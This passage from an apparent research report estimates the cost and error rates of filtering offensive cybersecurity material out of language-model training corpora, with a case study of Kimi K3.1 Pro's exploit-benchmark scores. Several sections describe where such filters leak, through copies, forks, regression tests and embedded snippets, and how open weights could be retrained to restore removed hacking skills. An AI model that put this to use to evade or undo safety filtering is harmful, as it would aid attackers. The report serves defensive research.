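Small classifiers tend to use the chips less efficiently. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 H100-hours to score FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens for educational value. Their classifier has about 109 million parameters, so each chip averaged about 150 trillion operations a second. At that rate, ModernBERT-base would need about 9,400 H100-hours.

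A separate speed test supports the higher figure. *Chinese ModernBERT with Whole-Word Masking* (2025) reports 180,100 tokens a second on long texts for a somewhat larger model of the same type, running on an A100, the H100's predecessor. At that speed, FineWeb would take 26,500 hours. An H100 has about three times the A100's peak speed, so it would take roughly 8,400 hours.

The scan would add about 2.3% to the chip time needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.2% to that needed for a 100-billion-parameter model.

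Larger classifiers need far more compute. *Essential-Web v1.0* labeled 23.6 billion pages in twelve categories by running a half-billion-parameter model on 512 AMD chips for about a week, or some 90,000 chip-hours. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* estimates more than 200,000 GPU-hours for running an 8-billion-parameter classifier over its whole corpus. By the formula, running a classifier that size takes a third of the compute needed to train a model of the same size on the same text.

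### Three filters for other subjects

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They first checked each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with two or more of the terms went to ModernBERT-large, a classifier with 395 million parameters, and the rest stayed in the corpus without further checks. Nearly 43 million of the 499 million documents (8.6%) went to the classifier.

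To build the blocklist, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to extract unusual terms from 15,231 research papers on the unwanted subjects and then check whether each term was relevant on its own. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their biology collection.

The pipeline used 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 0.83% of the number needed to train one 6.9-billion-parameter model. Language models that labelled documents or wrote extra examples used about two thirds of the operations, and running the classifier on the suspect documents used 29%. A larger corpus would need more scanning but not necessarily more labels, so labelling would take a smaller share of the total.

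Scanning the main training set took about twice as many operations as expected for 8.4% of the text, probably because the suspect documents were about twice as long as average. Longer documents have more chances to contain two listed terms.

A count of operations also leaves out idle time. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 needed to train one of the models. At training speed, the classifier's arithmetic would have taken only about 40 of the 2,880 chip-hours. Keyword search runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s may have been idle for much of the run. A developer could save money by finishing the keyword search on cheaper machines before renting any GPUs.

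Anthropic's filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several kinds of classifier, which differed greatly in cost:

- Matching names from a list was the cheapest.
- FastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, cost more than that but orders of magnitude less than a small language model.
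- A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached an F1 score of 0.94.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus.

Another method used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure how predictable each document was to a model that had seen harmful text, so it was also expensive.

The team chose the small fine-tuned model and ran it on the whole corpus. A two-step filter that combined it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differed from the test documents, which language models had written. Good test scores therefore didn't guarantee that the extra computing would improve the filter. Anthropic hasn't published the small model's size or the hours it used, so outsiders can't calculate the overhead.

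In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as the test subject. A classifier can score every token in a single pass, so scoring tokens takes about as much compute as scoring documents with the same network. Getting labels is the difficult part, because someone has to mark which words in each training example are medical.

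The labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones, leaving about 600 after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. The label was then extended to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

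Labelling a whole corpus this way would require running a 9-billion-parameter model over all of it. Rathi and Radford ran that model only on a sample, then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens. By the formula, the classifier takes about a fortieth as many operations per token. Scanning with it would add about 0.9% to the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 1.8% if the 224 million figure covers only one of the classifier's two networks.

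The labels can also be cheaper. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, and classifiers trained on those labels worked only slightly less well. This option matters for security because the researchers warn that a small model's features may not be detailed enough for harder subjects. A sparse autoencoder might have a feature for hacking but none that separates an exploit from a bug report.

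### Why security needs more checking

A keyword search works well when the unwanted subject has its own vocabulary. Few web pages outside virology mention "haemadsorption", for example. It works less well for security, which shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary programming. A payload can be the data in any web request, dependency injection is a standard way to organise a program, and engineers exploit a processor's cache to make code run faster.

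Cisco had trouble with keyword searches twice. Kassianik and colleagues first kept any page that contained one of about 800 security terms. This was fast and found most of the relevant pages, but it also let in so many irrelevant ones that they trained a classifier to replace it. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes using 795 keywords to look for security questions in other training datasets. A few very general terms caused a large share of the false matches, and the English list missed text in other languages.

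The 40% rule from the biology filter could help, but the comparison texts would have to come from software. The word "payload" looks like a good sign of hacking if the comparison texts are recipes and football reports, but not if they are programming manuals.

No one has measured what share of a web crawl would match a thorough list of attack terms and so need to go through a classifier. The keyword search for *CyberSecurity-100B* matched 0.22% of documents, but it was meant to find good training text. About 7.5% of the pages in a sample from *Essential-Web v1.0* are about computing, and that is a reasonable guess for the share that would match a list broad enough to catch many ordinary software pages. The table shows the cost of running ModernBERT-large on different shares of FineWeb, at the speed implied by Penedo and colleagues' job.

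| Share of tokens sent to the classifier | H100-hours | Operations, compared with training an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 55 | 0.004% |
| 7.5% | 1,900 | 0.12% |
| 17.5% (the share implied for the biology filter) | 4,400 | 0.29% |
| 100% | 25,000 | 1.6% |

Poor keywords would therefore add thousands of dollars to the cost, which matters to a university but hardly to a leading laboratory. If the keyword list selects more than about 38% of the text for ModernBERT-large, running ModernBERT-base on everything without the list would be cheaper.

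The stronger reason to worry about the amount of computing is that telling attack from defence may take a larger classifier. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* compared classifiers of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters for choosing factual documents. They got similar test scores but ranked documents very differently, and the documents the larger one rated highly improved the trained model most consistently. The developers then used a cascade, in which steps that need less computing reduce the text the large classifier has to read. This cut the computing more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. A security filter that performed the same way would leave about 5% of the attack material in the corpus.

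A classifier that reads only the beginning of a long document could miss an exploit near the end. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens at a time, and O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored too high. An average write-up by 0xdf would need three chunks. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT, found that the model's smaller version processed 8,192-token texts 2.65 times as fast as the next-fastest comparable model.

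### A separate classifier for code

A classifier trained on articles and forum posts learns from prose, and source code may contain very little of it. A keylogger and a keyboard shortcut program can use the same functions. Code datasets therefore need their own classifier, with its own labels and tests.

The computing is again affordable. Running a 149-million-parameter classifier over the 4.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v3 would take about 2,700 H100-hours at the slower speed. A developer could avoid most of that by classifying the README files first, then running the classifier on code only in the repositories that look suspicious. READMEs were a good guide to malware in the Android study described earlier. If each of the dataset's 173 million repositories had a README of 500 tokens, classifying them all would take about 50 H100-hours. This method would miss exploits that have no README,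 and it could miss malware whose author wrote a misleading one.

### Blocking a few websites

Blocking whole websites takes almost no computing, since a program only has to compare each page's address with a list. A list of 19 sources would cover three quarters of the exploit links in the NVD, but the rest are spread over more than 3,000 domains.

Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) counts 33.6 million registered domains in a single crawl. A list of every domain that vulnerability records link to would cover only about 0.01% of them and would miss any exploits on other sites.

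The developer of a coding model would also leave GitHub off the blocklist, so blocking could cover at most 52% of the exploit links for vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2025.

Copies weaken blocking further. If each copy of an exploit has a 25% chance of being on an unlisted site, the chance that at least one of *k* copies survives is 1 − 0.75ᵏ, or 58% for three copies. This estimate is probably too high for exploits, because the copies of one exploit are often all on large archives that a list would include. It may understate the problem for vulnerability records, since blocking the NVD would leave the weekly bulletins and searchable copies that other organisations publish.

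*Position* (2026), which warns that governments could use data filters for censorship, notes that keyword and domain blocking can remove specific facts fairly easily, but removing more abstract concepts takes a trained model. Attack techniques are closer to abstract concepts. A blocklist can remove Exploit-DB, but the same technique may also appear in a lecture, a bug report and a blog post.

Blocking makes more sense as a way to reduce the number of pages the classifier has to process. A developer could drop sites that publish little besides exploits and send pages from mixed sites to the classifier. Pages from the dropped sites could also be used to train the classifier.

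### Labels and expert review

Language models have made it cheap to label documents. Kassianik and colleagues replaced their keyword list by having Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite label 26,000 documents of under 1,024 tokens each. Those documents total at most 27 million tokens, which would cost $27 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages, which would cost about $320 at the same price if the pages were of average length for FineWeb.

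Someone still has to define the labels these methods use. For offensive material, that includes writing rules for difficult cases, such as a patch note that reveals the attack.

That takes experts, who are much more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP, a collection of test questions and documents on dangerous subjects including hacking, cost over $200,000 to create. They were filtering out biology material, so they used WMDP's hacking documents as examples of text to keep. Their classifier learned to let hacking material through and would need retraining before it could be used as a security filter.

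Checking the finished classifier takes experts too. At five minutes each, reading 1,000 flagged pages would take 83 hours and cost $8,300. Unflagged pages are quicker to check because most are obviously about something else. At 30 seconds each, reading 10,000 would cost another $8,300, but if one in 10,000 contained offensive security material, the expert would expect to find only one. Finding ten would mean reading 100,000 pages, which would cost $83,000, about three times the higher estimate for scanning FineWeb.

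Developers have an incentive to skip this part because it is expensive. Chen and colleagues reviewed samples of flagged documents by hand and found that the documents matched what the filter was meant to remove. They don't report a similar check of unflagged documents, which would have shown what the filter missed.

### Keeping the filter up to date

Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the August 2026 one has 2.14 billion pages. FineWeb's cleaning leaves an average of about 165 billion tokens per crawl. Scoring those tokens takes about 90 H100-hours, or $270, so a year of new crawls would cost about $3,200. Scoring the pages before cleaning would take roughly nine times as long.

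Much of that work repeats earlier work. Of the 2.10 billion pages in the June 2026 crawl, only 479 million (23%) had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. A developer could save the classifier's scores and skip pages that haven't changed. This would require comparing the text as well as the address, because someone may have added an exploit to an old page.

Changing the classifier costs more than scanning new pages. No blocklist would have included "React2Shell" before December 2025. Names like this go out of date quickly, but words for general techniques last longer, and a page about React2Shell will probably contain some of them. A developer who updates the classifier must either rescan the old crawls or accept that different parts of the corpus were classified by different standards. A full pass each year would cost up to $28,000, plus the cost of new labels and another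 expert review.

A developer who changes how text is prepared may also have to update the classifier. Yu and colleagues' classifier worked much worse on Nemotron-CC than on FineWeb, although both come from Common Crawl.

Developers could share these costs by publishing their labels, as *Essential-Web v1.0* does for general subjects. But a list of all the dangerous material a filter caught would help attackers find it. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but held back their filtered training data as a precaution. The risk may be smaller for security material because public archives already index exploits, but a list that also covered thousands of obscure blogs would still save attackers some searching.

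## How much harmless text would a filter remove, and how much attack material would it miss?

If 0.05% of FineWeb's documents are offensive security material, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000 would remove 11 million offensive documents and 24.5 million harmless ones. It would miss 1.2 million offensive documents. The harmless documents removed would make up only 0.1% of the corpus, too little to affect a model's general ability, but they could include a fifth of all defensive security text. In the one large case with published results, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed security data at two stages of training. The resulting model still solved 81.0% of the tasks in an exploit-writing test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data left in.

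### False alarms and misses

The 0.05% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual share. It amounts to 12.25 million of FineWeb's 24.5 billion documents, or about a tenth of those that Suryanto and colleagues flagged as being about cybersecurity. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with recall kept at 90%.

| Offensive share of corpus | False positive rate | Offensive documents removed | Offensive documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
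|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 11 million | 1.2 million | 24.5 million | 31% |
| 0.05% | 0.01% | 11 million | 1.2 million | 2.4 million | 82% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 110 million | 12 million | 24.4 million | 82% |
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 110 million | 12 million | 2.4 million | 98% |
| 0.005% | 0.1% | 1.1 million | 0.12 million | 24.5 million | 4% |

An offensive share of 0.5% is close to an upper limit, because reaching it would require nearly every document in the RedSage count to be offensive. The true share may well be below 0.05%. Six copies of every guide, write-up and exploit counted earlier would come to about 2 billion tokens, or 0.012% of FineWeb.

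The number of harmless documents a filter removes depends mostly on its false positive rate. Making the offensive class ten times larger would hardly change that number, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would spare 22 million harmless documents from removal. Both changes improve precision by about the same amount, but a developer can control only the false positive rate.

That rate doesn't affect how much attack material the filter misses. The number of missed documents is (1 − *r*)*pN*, where *r* is recall, *p* is the prevalence of attack material and *N* is the number of documents. Raising recall from 90% to 99% would cut the misses from 1.2 million to about 120,000.

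Raising a filter's cut-off makes it remove less harmless text but miss more offensive material. Suppose a developer raises the cut-off to lower the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, and recall falls from 90% to 60%. The filter then keeps 22 million more harmless documents and misses 3.7 million more offensive ones. The stricter cut-off is better only if missing one offensive document does less damage than losing about six harmless ones.

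Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% may be hard to reach. The RedSage classifier wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the harmless articles in its test set, and its false-positive rate on FineWeb could have been as high as 0.51%. At 0.5%, the filter would remove 122 million harmless documents, or 11 for every offensive one. That classifier only had to recognise the subject of a page, which is easier than telling attack from defence.

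A code filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would remove about 173,000 harmless repositories from The Stack v3. If the dataset has 34,000 malware and exploit repositories, the low estimate, the filter would remove more than five harmless repositories for each offensive one. At the high estimate of 198,000, the ratio would be about one to one.

### A small loss for the whole corpus

At FineWeb's average of about 700 tokens per document, 24.5 million documents contain about 17 billion tokens. A new Common Crawl snapshot adds about ten times as much after cleaning, so a developer could soon replace the lost volume with other text.

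The biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that models can tolerate losing much more data. Besides their two-step filter, they tried removing every document the blocklist caught, without using a classifier to pick out the harmless ones. This removed roughly a tenth of their data. They then tested the models on general knowledge, everyday reasoning and predicting the next word of a passage, and found no noticeable decline from filtering.

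These results don't rule out serious damage to one subject, because a broad test gives each subject little weight. MMLU, the general knowledge test that O'Brien and colleagues used, covers 57 subjects, including computer security. If a model's score in computer security fell from 75% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, its average across the subjects would drop by less than one percentage point.

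Security also overlaps with programming much more than dangerous biology does. Wrongly removing discussions of memory errors may weaken a model's coding ability, while wrongly removing an article about vaccines would not. The biology result therefore shows that a model can do without one tenth of a corpus, but removing a different tenth could do more harm.

### A large loss for defensive text

Most of the harmless pages that a classifier for attack material flags will probably be about security or programming. It will seldom flag a recipe or a football report, so the harmless text it removes won't be a random sample of the corpus.

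By the RedSage count, FineWeb has about 113 million documents on cybersecurity that aren't offensive, if the offensive share is 0.05%. The table shows how many of these the filter would remove.

| Share of false alarms that are defensive security pages | Defensive pages lost at a 0.1% false positive rate | Defensive pages lost at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 2.2% |
| Half | 11% | 1.1% |
| One in ten | 2.2% | 0.2% |

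A filter that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless documents could therefore remove more than a fifth of defensive security text. The loss could be worse by the Trend Micro count, which found only 20.3 million cybersecurity documents in FineWeb. That is fewer than the 24.5 million false alarms, so the filter could remove all of the defensive documents and millions of other harmless ones.

The overlap is hard to avoid because defenders have to describe attacks to stop them. A virus signature may contain a piece of the virus itself. Someone reading a patch that adds a check on the length of a file name can tell that long file names used to cause trouble. An administrator checking whether a file server allows access without a password runs the same command as an intruder.

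Simple filtering rules remove even more harmless material. For example, dropping every repository with a CVE number in its title would also remove fixes, practice applications, and many scanners that help companies find what they need to patch.

How much the loss matters depends on what the model is for. A coding assistant needs to recognise unsafe password handling, and might have learned this from an advisory that the filter removed. Other copies or explanations of the same mistake may survive, so removing 22% of the pages may remove less than 22% of the knowledge. Nobody seems to have trained models with and without a filter for attack material and then tested them on defensive work such as reviewing code or writing patches.

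A developer can reduce the loss in several ways:

- Exempt trusted defensive sources, such as government bulletins and software vendors' advisories. Any exploits on those pages would get through.
- Include many defensive pages among the classifier's harmless training examples. O'Brien and colleagues' filter learned to keep hacking documents this way, and the same method should work for advisories and detection rules.
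- Add defensive text back after filtering. Hand-picked collections are small enough for experts to check.
- Remove only the dangerous passage. Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens reduced a model's medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to its other abilities.

Removing passages should work well for an advisory that ends with a ten-line exploit. It would do little for a detection rule, because most of the rule's content is the description of the attack.

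Developers should also measure the false positive rate on defensive pages separately, because the overall rate can hide a high rate on those pages. This takes little work. If the filter wrongly flags 22% of defensive pages, a random sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points.

### Copies and near-copies

How many distinct attacks a filter with 90% recall removes from a corpus depends on how similar the copies of each text are. Suppose the 12.25 million offensive documents are about 2 million distinct texts with six copies each. The filter misses about 1.2 million documents whether or not the copies are identical. If they are identical, the classifier gives all six the same score, and about 200,000 texts remain with all their copies. If the copies differ enough for the classifier to score each one independently, the chance that at least one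 copy of a text remains is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, so about 960,000 texts remain.

FineWeb is probably closer to the first case, since most of its copies seem to be the same page from different crawls. Reposted exploits are closer to the second, because one archive may include a long description while another gives only the code, and a blogger may quote half the code with comments in between.

A developer could group similar documents and drop a whole group whenever the classifier flags one member. If the classifier's errors were independent across copies, an offensive text with six copies would escape about one time in a million. But the risk of wrongly flagging a harmless text with six copies would also rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%. Grouping also fails for translations, short excerpts and rewritten versions, which MinHash doesn't match.

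Forks cause similar problems in code datasets. Blocking one exploit repository by name leaves its forks in place, and comparing files would catch only unchanged forks.

### Attack code inside ordinary documents

Attack code also appears in text that is mostly about something else. A 5,000-token forum thread might contain a 100-token exploit, which is 2% of the text. The exploit may barely change the score a classifier gives the whole thread, much as adding a comment hardly changed the output of the filters that Graf and colleagues tested.

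Splitting the thread into ten pieces and scoring each one makes the exploit easier to find, because it then fills a fifth of one piece. It also gives a harmless thread ten chances to trigger a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per piece and the errors are independent, about 1% of harmless threads would be flagged. The developer could remove only the flagged piece, but the rest of the thread may then make little sense.

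Regression tests are another source of attack material. When developers fix a bug, they often add a test that runs the program on the input that used to break it, so they'll notice if the bug comes back. If the bug was a vulnerability, that input may serve as a proof of concept. Roughly 8,000 of the patches that *PoCEvolve* examined included test files. Even if only half of those patches have tests that trigger the flaw, the tests would cover about half as many vulnerabilities as GitHub's dedicated exploit repositories do.

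These tests are in reputable projects, alongside thousands of others that also feed programs strange input. A filter based on the repository's name or README would miss them. A filter that classified each file separately might flag them, but it could also flag ordinary tests that help a model learn to write reliable software.

Bug trackers have the same mixture on a larger scale. By Dang and colleagues' figures, Red Hat's and PHP's trackers hold about 168,000 reports that give steps for triggering a fault. Most describe ordinary crashes, and the person who files a report may not know whether the crash is also a security flaw. Removing all of these reports would take many good examples of how to diagnose a fault out of a coding model's training data, while keeping them all would let in some working attacks.

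Even a filter that removed all the attack material probably wouldn't stop a model from using an exploit it found online. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous biological information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a web search.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how removing security data affected a very large model. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large corpus. Much of this post-training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it.

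Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported for Reuters that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and reinforcement learning environments while keeping its general coding skills. The company didn't want a model with open weights to advance the limits of AI hacking ability.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training grew. Moonshot traced this to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between the initial training on a huge corpus and the later practice on tasks, and typically uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text.

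Moonshot doesn't appear to have filtered the original corpus. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (Park, 2026), a summary for Korean developers, reports that K3.1 Pro starts from the same base model as Kimi K3, without new pretraining. The base model therefore still had whatever it had learned about hacking from web pages and code when Moonshot began removing data. Filtering a web crawl before any training might have a larger effect.

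None of these accounts specifies how much data Moonshot removed. Maier notes that the announcement gives no details of the training data. Without that amount or the filter's error rates, we can't tell whether Moonshot removed nearly all the security data or only the most obvious part.

### What the exploit test measured

Moonshot used its own test, which Park calls xdev-bench-hard. According to Maier, the tasks involve recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task to make the program run code that the model chooses.

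| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Constantin (2026) gives all four scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The unfiltered version scored 57 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and removing the data reduced that gain by less than 10 points, about a sixth.

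The filter may reduce success more on a single attempt than over three. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a 90.5% success rate over three attempts would mean about 54% per attempt, and 81.0% would mean about 42%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but the filter would matter less to an attacker who can try many times than to one who has to succeed the first time.

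The test also seems small. The four percentages could come from as few as 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. In that case, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer tasks after the data removal. If the removal had no real effect and the two versions differed on two tasks by luck, the released version would do worse on both one time in four. The test could instead have 42, 63 or 84 tasks. With 84, the gap would be eight tasks, and luck would be a much less likely explanation.

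### How much credit the corpus filter deserves

Moonshot changed both the mid-training text and the reinforcement learning tasks at once. Separating their effects would have required four versions of the model, but the published scores cover two.

| | Security tasks kept | Security tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Security text kept | 90.5% | Not reported |
| Security text removed | Not reported | 81.0% |

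The missing scores could support very different conclusions. If removing only the practice tasks, or only the text, also gave 81.0%, then removing the other as well had no further effect. The two could also substitute for each other, so that removing either one alone had little effect and only removing both changed the score.

Practice may matter more. Reinforcement learning was the main difference between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and hacking practice also improved the models that Zhuo and colleagues trained on simulated sessions. But this is only a guess, because K3.1 Pro also went through new mid-training.

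The released version's score is also 48 points above Kimi K3's. The removal may have missed some security data, in the ways described above. General coding practice may also have taught the model skills that exploits require, such as reading unfamiliar code, running it and working out why an attempt failed. No security filter would remove that practice, and a company that sells a coding model would want to keep it.

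Moonshot's aim may also explain part of the result. The company wanted K3.1 Pro to stay behind closed models that had been available for at least three months, Maier reports, and it argued that open models help defenders check neglected software. That aim didn't require removing as much as possible, so the 81.0% shows what one moderate effort achieved, and a stricter one might achieve more.

### Tests since the release

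Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, evaluated Kimi K3.1 Pro before its weights came out. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model scored 64% on the company's Cyber Index, up from 41% for Kimi K3, and 95% on a second security test, up from 58%. It scored 67% on a general test of work in a computer terminal, up from 13%.

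These results confirm that K3.1 Pro is much better at security tasks than its predecessor, even with security data removed. They can't show how the removal affected the model, because Artificial Analysis compared K3.1 Pro with its predecessor, not with a version trained on the security data. The large gain on terminal work also doesn't show that the removal left general coding unharmed, because an unfiltered version might have scored higher.

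NIST reports that its AI testing centre, CAISI, earlier measured Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that follows the steps of developing an exploit. This gives a second baseline for K3, close to its 33.3% on Moonshot's own test, though the tasks differ. Running K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would show how much it improves on K3 in a test that Moonshot didn't design.

Anyone with enough computing power can now do this, because Moonshot had published the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Measuring the filter's effect would also require the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has good reason not to release.

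Open weights also let people try to train the missing skills back in. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of dangerous biology text. Public exploits total about 290 million tokens, so someone could try a similar experiment on K3.1 Pro with the exploit archives. Retraining might succeed more easily on K3.1 Pro, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began, while K3.1 Pro started from a base model whose training data had apparently never been filtered for security text.
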